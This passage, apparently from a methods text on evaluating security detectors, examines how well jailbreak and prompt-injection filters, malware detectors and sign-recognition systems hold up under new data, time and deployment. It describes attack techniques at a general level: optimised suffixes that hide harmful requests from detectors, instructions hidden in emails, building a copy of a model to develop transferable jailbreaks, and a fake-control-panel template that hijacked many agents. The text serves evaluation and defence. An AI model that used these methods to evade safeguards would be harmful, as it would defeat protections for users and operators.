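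*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to 706 image models, testing them on six kinds of unfamiliar attack and, separately, on 23 kinds of change to the images, such as fog, blur or a new source of photographs. Among CIFAR-10 models trained against small changes to each pixel, robust accuracy fell by 18 points on average in both tests. A model's resistance to the familiar attack predicted its resistance to larger pixel changes, or to pixel changes measured in another way, with a straight line explaining over 70% of the variation between models. It explained almost none of the variation in resistance to an attack that slightly warps the image.

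Detectors for language models were just as uneven. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several on twelve families of published jailbreaks, with thresholds that wrongly flagged about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, a detector called MTK caught 74% of attacks on average across the families. It caught 95.6% of one family, AutoDAN, but only 0.2% of another, SAA, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. In a more varied set of 850 SAA prompts, removing the string raised detection from 0.7% to 96.9%, so the string had been hiding the requests from the detector.

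Developers can try to repair a detector by giving it examples of the attack family it misses. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half of them malicious. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with SAA-like ones, detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral 7B, the same replacement lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Developers who repair a detector this way need to retest it on all the old families and on one they haven't used yet.

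Biswas tested three released detectors, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Hidden scams and misinformation missed | Other hidden instructions missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
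| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |

The "other hidden instructions" were in emails and tables and told the assistant, for example, to translate its answer or write it in emojis. All three detectors missed most of these, although they caught most jailbreaks. The sets of hidden attacks were small (60 scams and false claims, and 150 other instructions), but sampling error can't explain a gap between 1% and 69%. A company that chose an email filter by its results on jailbreaks would learn little about how it handles instructions hidden in emails.

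### New data and old thresholds

New data can also raise the false-positive rate, as with ProtectAI-v2, which flagged 39.7% of harmless documents. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At those thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then generally caught fewer attacks. Detection by a simple probe on Llama 2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5%, so the Dolly results overstated how many attacks it could catch at a 5% false-positive rate on real prompts.

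Fomin's results include a case similar to the email filter, using internal emails from the American energy company Enron that became public. A probe trained on some of these emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in its test set. A probe trained on none of them wrongly flagged 17.4% of a larger sample of Enron emails.

Whether a new threshold can repair a detector depends on whether the detector still tends to score attacks above harmless documents. Biswas also used a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector. At its old threshold, it missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions that weren't scams or misinformation. Its AUC on them was still 0.91, which means most attacks scored higher than most harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. ProtectAI-v2's AUC on the same kind of attack was 0.42, worse than guessing, so moving its threshold would not have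 made it useful.

Researchers can also write new test data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares detectors on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored best on the published prompts, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points. The published prompts may have leaked into Qwen3Guard's training data. But the new prompts were also better disguised, so the fall may reflect a harder kind of attack. A third set, newly written in the style of the published prompts, would help separate these explanations. If leakage were the cause, Qwen3Guard should do badly on that set too.

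Contests can regularly supply new attacks. Gray Swan, for example, repeated its contest on prompt injection several times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Reweighting a result for a new population

If researchers know the success rate for each type of attack, they can estimate the overall rate for a population with a different mix:

success rate in the target = sum over types of (success rate for the type × share of the type in the target)

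Suppose the researchers test the email filter on 1,000 new injection messages. Of 900 plain commands, 9 succeed (1%), and of 100 instructions disguised as part of a conversation, 20 succeed (20%). The overall success rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. For a customer who receives 30% plain commands and 70% disguised instructions, it would be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3%. If 40% of both types succeed without the filter, the filter stops 93% of otherwise successful injections in the test but only 64% at this customer. The claim that it stops "nine in ten" would therefore be false for this customer, although the filter is the same.

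The estimate for the customer is also less certain, because it relies mainly on the 100 disguised messages. Its standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the estimate on the test's mix of messages.

The formula assumes each type succeeds equally often in both places. This could be false at a law firm, where disguised instructions may look more like ordinary mail. The formula also assumes the researchers tested every type. If 10% of a customer's attacks arrive in calendar invitations, which nobody tested, and the rest follow the 90/10 mix, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 12.6%.

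The method is more limited in security because attackers can choose which attacks to send, whereas hospital patients can't choose their ages. An attacker who discovers that disguised instructions work twenty times as often will stop sending plain commands. Against an informed attacker, the relevant figure therefore tends towards 20%, the highest rate in the weighted average, whatever the mix in the test. With Biswas's figures for the larger Prompt-Guard-2, a mix of 90% jailbreaks and 10% non-scam hidden instructions gives a miss rate of 7.8%, but an attacker who sends only those hidden instructions gets 69.3% of them past the detector. An attacker may also switch to a type that nobody has tested, and the formula can't be applied without a measured rate for that type.

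The average success rate is still useful because many attackers keep sending whatever is cheapest. To forecast next month's losses, a company can weight each attack's success rate by how often that attack appears in its own records, although those records omit attacks that nobody noticed. Researchers can reweight false-positive rates with more confidence, because ordinary users don't choose their messages to defeat the filter.

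### Whether rankings survive

Methods may keep the same ranking on new data even when their scores fall. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) retested existing classifiers on newly collected photographs for ImageNet. On one version of the new test set, the 13 classifiers with the best original scores each moved by at most one place. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to error rates on other image collections, but that rankings carry over better. It cites Salaudeen and Hardt's argument that stable rankings are enough to track engineering progress in computer vision.

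Rankings of defences are less dependable. For most of the image changes that Li and colleagues tested, robust accuracy on the original images explained over 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on the changed ones. But one method fell from 22nd to 57th place, largely because it lost much of its robustness on noisy images. Another rose from 70th to 3rd because it did well against unfamiliar attacks. Nobody had adapted those attacks to individual models, so the rise could also mean that they worked badly against this defence. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's lead over another can disappear when the same kind of change becomes only slightly stronger.

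In later tests of language-model detectors, the better detector changed with the model or the type of attack. Fomin compared a probe that used a model's raw internal signals with one that used simpler features extracted from them. On held-out datasets, the raw-signal probe was more accurate on Llama 3.1 8B (81.8% vs. 74.5%) but less accurate on Gemma 3 27B (68.3% vs. 76.2%). In Biswas's tests, the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed fewer jailbreaks than ProtectAI-v2 but missed more instructions hidden in documents.

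A stable ranking can help a company choose between two filters, or help researchers decide which method to develop, but it doesn't show that the best filter is good enough. If two filters let through 4% and 8% of injections in a test but 60% and 70% in use, the ranking was right, yet neither filter gives much protection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a public attack contest, reports attack success rates near 100% across a range of models, so a buyer would gain little from knowing which model ranked first. A claim about security needs an absolute attack success rate under a stated threat model.

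### When attacks transfer between models

An attacker who can't see inside a commercial model can develop an attack on an open model and then try it on the commercial one. If the attack works there too, researchers say it transfers. Attacks can transfer between models of very different sizes. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a jailbreak prompt that produced unsafe answers from both Llama 3 70B and OPT-125m, which has less than a five-hundredth as many parameters.

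*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier explanations of why attacks transfer, including similar gradients, model complexity, and a tendency of different models to rely on the same fragile features. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that whether a jailbreak transfers depends on how strongly it works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They also made attacks transfer more often by training the first model on the second one's answers to harmless questions. An attacker may therefore be able to use a model's harmless answers to build a better copy for developing attacks, even if the model refuses every harmful request.

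Whether results carry over also depends on the form of the attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations fail to.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Some strategies worked for 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several model families. But the organisers also released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, and on none of the closed models. These 95 are a selection, so we can't infer from them how often attacks transfer in general.

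An attack developed on one model proves that a second model is vulnerable if it succeeds there, but its failure is little evidence that the second model is secure, because an attack developed for that model might still work.

### Small open models as stand-ins

Researchers often experiment on small open models, which cost little to run, don't change without notice and allow attacks that need gradients. Evertz and colleagues use the term "surrogate fallacy" for drawing conclusions from models that don't represent the ones in use. They say that claims about other model sizes or families generally need an experiment on those models.

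Results can vary widely between models. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a dataset of injections, the probe detected 98.9% of its attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3.5 2B. In the contest with 13 models, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A small model can make an attack look less dangerous than it is. It may follow an instruction to forward the latest invoice but fail to find the invoice, while a more capable model would complete the task. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models lost more accuracy when jailbroken, which also suggests that testing on them can understate the danger. A small model can also overstate the danger to a commercial model if the commercial model's developer has trained it more thoroughly to resist attacks or added filters.

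The email filter reads only the text of a message, so it blocks the same messages whichever model the assistant uses. The attack's success rate still depends on how many of the remaining messages the assistant obeys. If the filter let 20 of the 200 messages through and the assistant obeyed 8 of them, the success rate would be 4%. With a new model, the assistant might obey 18, and the rate would be 9%.

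Researchers who want to generalise to new models should count each model as one observation, however many prompts they send it. Suppose a defence works on all four models in a random sample. By the method used earlier for tests with no successful attacks, the 95% upper limit on the share of models where it fails is 53%. Models from the same family provide even less evidence, because a defence tends to work on all of them or fail on all of them. Testing dozens of unrelated models is rarely practical, but researchers can run the full experiment on open models and repeat a random part of it on the commercial model their claim concerns.

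## Results over time and at realistic attack rates

The researchers tested the company's email filter on 200 messages, all written in one week and all containing an attack. The company will sell the filter to people whose mail will change over the coming years and is almost entirely harmless. The result may not hold next year, and customers can't tell from it how many of the filter's alarms will be real.

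### How a random split leaks the future

Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code because their makers modify earlier versions. Suppose 50 variants of a new family appeared during 2016. If a researcher trains a detector on a random 90% of all programs and tests it on the rest, the training set will include about 45 of the variants, and the detector will easily recognise the other five. A detector installed in January 2016 would have been trained on none of them.

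To measure the effect of this temporal leakage, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They proposed three constraints on any such test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may tell them apart by age, for example because the malware predates a function that newer apps use.
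- The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in real use. They chose 10%, since estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

They then tested Drebin, the detector from the app-market experiment, and MaMaDroid, which models how the functions in an app call one another. For the time-ordered test, they trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. These are the F1 scores, with the same share of malware in training and testing:

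| Split | Share of malware | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With 90% malware, the decline almost disappears, but only because the test is too easy. A program that called every app malicious would have an F1 score of 0.95. MaMaDroid's developers had reported a score of up to 0.99 on a collection with 86% malware.

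The fall from 0.91 to 0.58 may overstate the effect of time. Drebin trained on apps from all three years in the random split but on only one year's apps in the time-ordered split, so the smaller training set could explain part of the difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a detector once and tracking its scores on successively newer apps.

### Area under time

Pendlebury and colleagues summarise such a series of scores as the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods,

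AUT = 1/(N − 1) × sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2

Suppose a detector's F1 scores in four successive months are 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, and the mean of these three averages is the AUT, 0.65. A detector that scored 0.65 every month would have the same AUT, but a company that planned to replace its detector after two months would be better off with the first detector.

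Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) published an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They compared Drebin with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. With random splits, the F1 score was 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, the AUT was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin.

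Drebin's AUT was 0.75 for the first three months and 0.31 for the first three months of 2017. The training set was the same throughout, so its size can't explain this decline. Drebin's AUT recovered to 0.55 in late 2018, then dropped to 0.14 in the last three months. DeepDrebin did better in the second year and Drebin in the third, although their four-year figures are nearly equal.

Vendors usually update their detectors, so a test without updates can make a product look worse than it would be in practice. When Kan and colleagues retrained both detectors every month on all the new apps, AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, but this required 201,490 labelled apps. Labelling only the 1% of apps each detector was least certain about raised AUT to 0.63 and 0.65, which is almost half the improvement with a hundredth of the labels.

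Other detectors' performance has declined more slowly. On Windows malware, Kan and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months. Much of the decline came at the start of 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately made its 2018 malware harder to detect, so time was not the only cause. On malicious PDF files, AUT was 0.97, but the test covered only ten weeks. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 score of an older Windows detector fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over four successive periods between June 2023 and December 2024. *PP3D* (2025) reports that its detector of manipulative web pages caught 97.8% of attacks collected well after its training data, with 1% false positives.

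### Lucky years and unreliable dates

Two tests can meet all three constraints and still give different results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that met the constraints and covered the same years. All five detectors scored higher on the same dataset.

The choice of training year also mattered. Chow and colleagues trained each detector on one year of the harder dataset and tested it on the next. The AUT of a detector called MalScan was 0.45, 0.42 and 0.53 in the first three tests and 0.83 in the last. It beat Drebin only in the last test, so a paper that used only that test would have ranked the two wrongly for most of the period. The researchers call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits. Drebin's mean was 0.72 (standard deviation 0.06) and MalScan's was 0.56 (standard deviation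 0.16).

Researchers also need reliable dates to put apps in order. An attacker can change the date stored in an app's code, and old malware sometimes reappears years later. Another common choice is the date someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners on a file. Chow and colleagues found that these dates bore little relation to when apps appeared on Google Play. They recommend using upload dates to model what a store contained at a given time.

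Choosing a model or an alarm threshold using data from the test period is test leakage, even when the data are split correctly by date, as *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns.

### Ordinary change and attackers who respond

Some of the decay comes from changes in legitimate activity. *DRIFT* (2026) tests detectors of malicious web domains, trained on domain names from 2017 to 2019. In later years the detectors wrongly flagged more legitimate domains because businesses had adopted new naming styles, for reasons unrelated to evading detection.

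*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) defines adversarial drift as a change that affects only malicious examples, depends on the deployed detector, and is meant to defeat it.

A time-ordered split of old data captures ordinary change and attackers' responses to the detectors of that time, but not their response to a new detector. People who wrote malware in 2015 weren't trying to evade a detector built years later. Similarly, if the email filter looks for certain phrases, last year's mail shows how often attackers used them when they had no reason to avoid them. Researchers therefore need an adaptive attack as well as a time-ordered test.

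*REPLICANT* (2026) tests malware detectors both over time and under attack. Without updates, the average AUT was 0.27, and attacks designed with full knowledge of the detectors succeeded 99.9% of the time. Updating the detectors on selected new samples raised AUT to 0.50 but lowered the attack success rate only to 98.2%. Adversarial training reduced attack success to nearly zero but raised AUT only to 0.30. With both updates and adversarial training, 19.4% of the attacks succeeded. A developer who used only a historical split would have preferred the updates and missed that they gave almost no protection against these attacks. The test favored the defenders in one way, since they updated their methods while the attackers kept the ones they had learned at the start.

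### Do safeguards for language models decay?

There is some evidence that jailbreak detectors also get worse over time, but it is weaker than the evidence for malware detectors. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

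The detector still caught most jailbreaks, so this decay was much milder than Drebin's. But about 3,000 of the jailbreaks were simulated from only 76 templates, which came from a website where users shared and rated them. Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate which templates people would have used each day, so a few popular templates could account for much of the rise. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so their result reflects changes in which jailbreaks were popular, not attackers' responses to the defence.

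Weekly retraining largely solved the problem in this dataset, even when the detector supplied its own labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector retrained on its own labels caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as with human labels. The original detector caught 95.8%. Training on its own labels works only if jailbreaks change slowly. If attackers switched to a completely new technique, the detector would label their prompts harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

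Evidence from a product in use is harder to interpret. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Monitoring from April to June found threats that got past it, and the study examines six of them. Three were new jailbreak techniques, but the other three were kinds of harmful content that the filter had never covered. Because the researchers selected the six cases, the study can't show how fast the filter's miss rate rose.

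Other studies keep the attacks fixed and change the model. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreaks on 12 models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer ones. The newer models may resist jailbreaks better in general, or their developers may have trained them on these particular jailbreaks. Old attacks can still work, though. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed injections from a contest to attack an email assistant, unchanged, on models the contest hadn't used. The injections succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22% on GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high. Neither study measures how well a fixed safeguard stops newer attacks.

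Scores from successive editions of a benchmark don't establish whether a safeguard has become less effective over time, because the test may have changed along with the models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that choices in the evaluation process could have influenced the results of its two earlier versions. To measure the decline, researchers would need to keep the safeguard, the judge and the number of attempts fixed, and collect new attacks at regular intervals.

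### When attacks are rare

Suppose the email filter flags 90% of injections and only 1% of harmless messages, and one message in 10,000 carries an injection. A million messages would then include 100 injections, and the filter would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, which is 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 would be real, or 0.9%. A user who receives 100 messages a day would see a false alarm about once a day and receive an injection about once every hundred days.

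If π is the share of messages that carry an attack, the general formula is

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are now the filter's true-positive and false-positive rates. People who see a false-positive rate of 1% tend to assume that most alarms are real, because they ignore π. This is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson applied to the detection of computer intrusions in 2000, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts.

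Some common measures hide the problem. The table shows the same filter on a test set in which half the messages are attacks, and on realistic mail:

| Measure | Half attacks | One attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Accuracy improves at a realistic attack rate, but a filter that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, at 99.99%. Precision and F1 reveal the problem only if the test set has a realistic proportion of attacks or the researchers recalculate both metrics for that proportion.

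A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Neither quantity depends on how common attacks are, so the curve and the area under it (AUC) stay the same when attacks become rarer. A filter could catch no attacks at any false-positive rate below 0.01% and still have an AUC of 0.9999. Researchers can instead report only the part of the curve below a false-positive rate that users would accept.

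Comparing detectors only at low false-positive rates can change which one looks better. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two injection detectors with almost identical areas under the precision–recall curve, 0.9985 and 0.9979. At false-positive rates below 10%, the detector with the lower score did better, with a partial ROC area of 0.937 against 0.850. Even that limit is far too high for the email filter, since a 10% false-positive rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms per million messages.

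Low precision matters more or less depending on what happens after an alarm. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They still preferred to have analysts sort through the alarms than to miss attacks. Most email users have no analysts to do this. The company could send flagged messages to a second filter with the same error rates. If the two filters made mistakes independently, 81 true and about 100 false alarms would remain per million messages, raising precision to 45%. In practice, a harmless message that resembles an attack may well trigger both filters.

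Researchers rarely know the true share of attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies how common injections are on public web pages, but the rate in a company's email could be quite different. It is better to choose a range of plausible rates before the test, as *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) does for malware. Its range includes one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones. At that ratio, 62% of the email filter's alarms would be real, compared with 8% at one attack in a thousand messages.

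If one message in 10,000 is an attack and the filter catches 90% of injections, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009% for half its alarms to be real. By the rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials, researchers would have to run the filter on about 33,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to support a claim that its false-positive rate is that low.

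## From the laboratory to deployed systems

In the experiment, the researchers fed each message directly to the email filter. In the company's product, the same message would first have to pass the mail provider's spam filter, and the assistant might need the user's approval before writing to a new address. A criminal might also skip the assistant and telephone the accounts department. A laboratory result can overstate the danger to a product because the product's other parts also stop attacks, or understate it because those parts have weaknesses of their own.

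### A model as one part of a product

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, describe Facebook's defences against spam. Someone who wants to post a forbidden image with a link has to get past four layers:

1. The first looks for automated activity, such as scripts and bots.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting much faster than ordinary users do.
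4. The fourth examines the content, using the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack.

A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer caught them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or delay acting, and the same post may get different responses each time. This makes search attacks harder, because they need a clear response to each attempt. If a service suspended an account after ten blocked messages, the 800-query search used by Nasr and colleagues might need 80 accounts, unless the attacker had a private copy of the system to practise on.

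For a product with k layers, let p₁ be the chance of passing the first layer, and let each later p be the chance of passing that layer after passing all the earlier ones. Then

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose that, when each layer is tested separately, the spam filter lets 20% of injection messages through, 4% of injection messages make the assistant try to forward an invoice, and users approve a quarter of such requests. If the layers fail independently, the overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.2%. But the layers may fail on the same messages. If the messages that get past the assistant's filter are also the ones that look most like ordinary mail, the spam filter may let nearly all of them through. The success rate would then be close to 0.04 × 0.25, or 1%.

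Preprocessing can expose a system to new attacks. Many products shrink an image before passing it to the classifier, and Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on this step. The classifier correctly labels the shrunken image, but that image no longer shows what the original showed. Researchers who feed images straight to the classifier can't find this weakness.

The account of Facebook's system explains why testing one classifier reveals little about the whole system. But it includes no failure rates for any layer, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how secure the system is.

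### Cheap tricks against a phishing detector

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. In August 2022 they searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six.

They then examined the logs of a security company's commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated or belonged to the 40 most targeted websites, and sent 9,174 to human analysts because their classification was uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through these pages for possible attempts to fool the classifiers and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the others were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

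The attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other elements on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. None of these requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks for decades to confuse software that reads text in images.

The study is good evidence that simple tricks cause problems for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. Its sample came from pages on which the detector's results were uncertain. A strong attack may instead produce a wrong result with high confidence, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also selected pages by eye, but many gradient attacks are designed to be invisible to people. They acknowledge that they can't rule out gradient methods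 and that only the attackers could say for certain how they made a page.

### Measuring what an attack costs

Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this measure on a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners used 320 queries, and the other three teams used 343, 608 and 9,982.

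By that measure, the winning attack took about half as much effort as the one in third place. But the winners were two specialists who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team probably automated most of its queries and spent little human effort. Elapsed days are a poor measure of work too, since the winners had waited to see how others did. The contest broke ties by query count, which encouraged entrants to spend time to save queries, whereas a criminal with cheap queries would use more of them to finish sooner.

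In a malware contest the year before, the winning defence combined several kinds of detection, including a layer meant to catch attackers who query the detector repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by using a known technique, hiding each malicious program inside another program.

### Preparing for stronger attackers

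Some practitioners conclude that defending against gradient attacks isn't urgent. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a public exchange in 2022 that ordinary attacks deserve priority because many already get past detectors. He added that a criminal's main expense is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable trace, rather than optimising an attack. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale.

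Battista Biggio, who researches attacks on machine learning, replied that such work finds blind spots and makes attacks harder to carry out. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two men were discussing different threat models. Berlin had mass attacks in mind, while researchers often study a subtle attacker who may need to succeed only once.

They recommend that threat models include the attacker's and defender's costs, so that companies can weigh the price of a defence against the likelihood and damage of the attack. They also defend research on attackers with limited knowledge. One of their reviewers agreed when the attacker can only send queries, but not when the defence breaks Kerckhoffs' principle by relying on secrecy.

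The case for preparing is stronger than current attacks suggest, because once one expert discovers an attack, others can reuse it with little effort. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the report on the contest with 464 participants, describes a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all by one person. The attacks share a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, the template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

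### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Research on traffic signs allows a direct comparison between laboratory models and products. In a hiding attack, someone puts a printed pattern on a sign so that a car doesn't recognise it. In an appearing attack, a poster makes the car recognise a sign that isn't there.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) on four recent cars from leading brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they developed each attack on two publicly available machine-learning models and hoped it would transfer to the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise a 25 mph speed limit, which made five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair against three attacks, each developed on two models, gave 30 combinations.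 They tested each combination three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, though each worked in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attacks transferred between research models. FTE, the attack with the best reported rate, never worked on these cars.

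The two averages measure different things. Earlier researchers mostly counted the share of video frames in which a model missed the sign. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The difference matters because a car can remember a sign it no longer sees. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars remembered the sign until they had passed it. A hiding attack on such a car must work during the whole approach, while an appearing attack needs to work only briefly.

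They divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to recognise and remember a sign. If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates in the segments, then

success of a hiding attack = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

success of an appearing attack = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

With five segments and a rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to attacks on research models that the attacker knew completely:

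| Attack | Reported success on other research models | Combinations that worked on cars | Average success per frame on a known model | Estimated success if the car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On a known model, the appearing version of SIB had about a third of the hiding version's success rate per frame. With memory included, its estimated success rate was 87.6%, almost twice that of the hiding version.

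Memory can't explain all the failures on real cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on the stop sign, and both successful attacks were on a car that has it. The attacks may have transferred badly to the cars' unknown models. The formula also multiplies the rates as if the segments were independent. If a pattern works well throughout some approaches and badly throughout others, the true success rate of a hiding attack will be higher than the product.

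The test speed may explain some failures too. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph but only about 2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to remember a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives a success rate of 24% at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. The researchers drove slowly for safety, which probably made the hiding attacks look less dangerous than they would be in traffic.

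With only three runs, a combination that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, by the 95% upper limit used earlier. Wang and colleagues explain that three runs of every test took more than two hours per car, and that the light would change during a longer session. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only four of those brands, and one model from each, so the results may apply to far fewer cars.

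### Public attack contests

Contests let many people attack language models in ways that a research team might not think of, but the researchers give up control over who attacks and how hard they try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. Such rules encourage participants to repeat whatever already works. The organisers warn that OpenAI's o3 model may have a higher attack success rate because it was added late, when participants may already have learned which attacks worked.

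Success rates from contests depend heavily on the denominator. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, participants could try an attack, look at the response and decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates use all attempts, so any successful attack that a participant did not submit counted as a failure.

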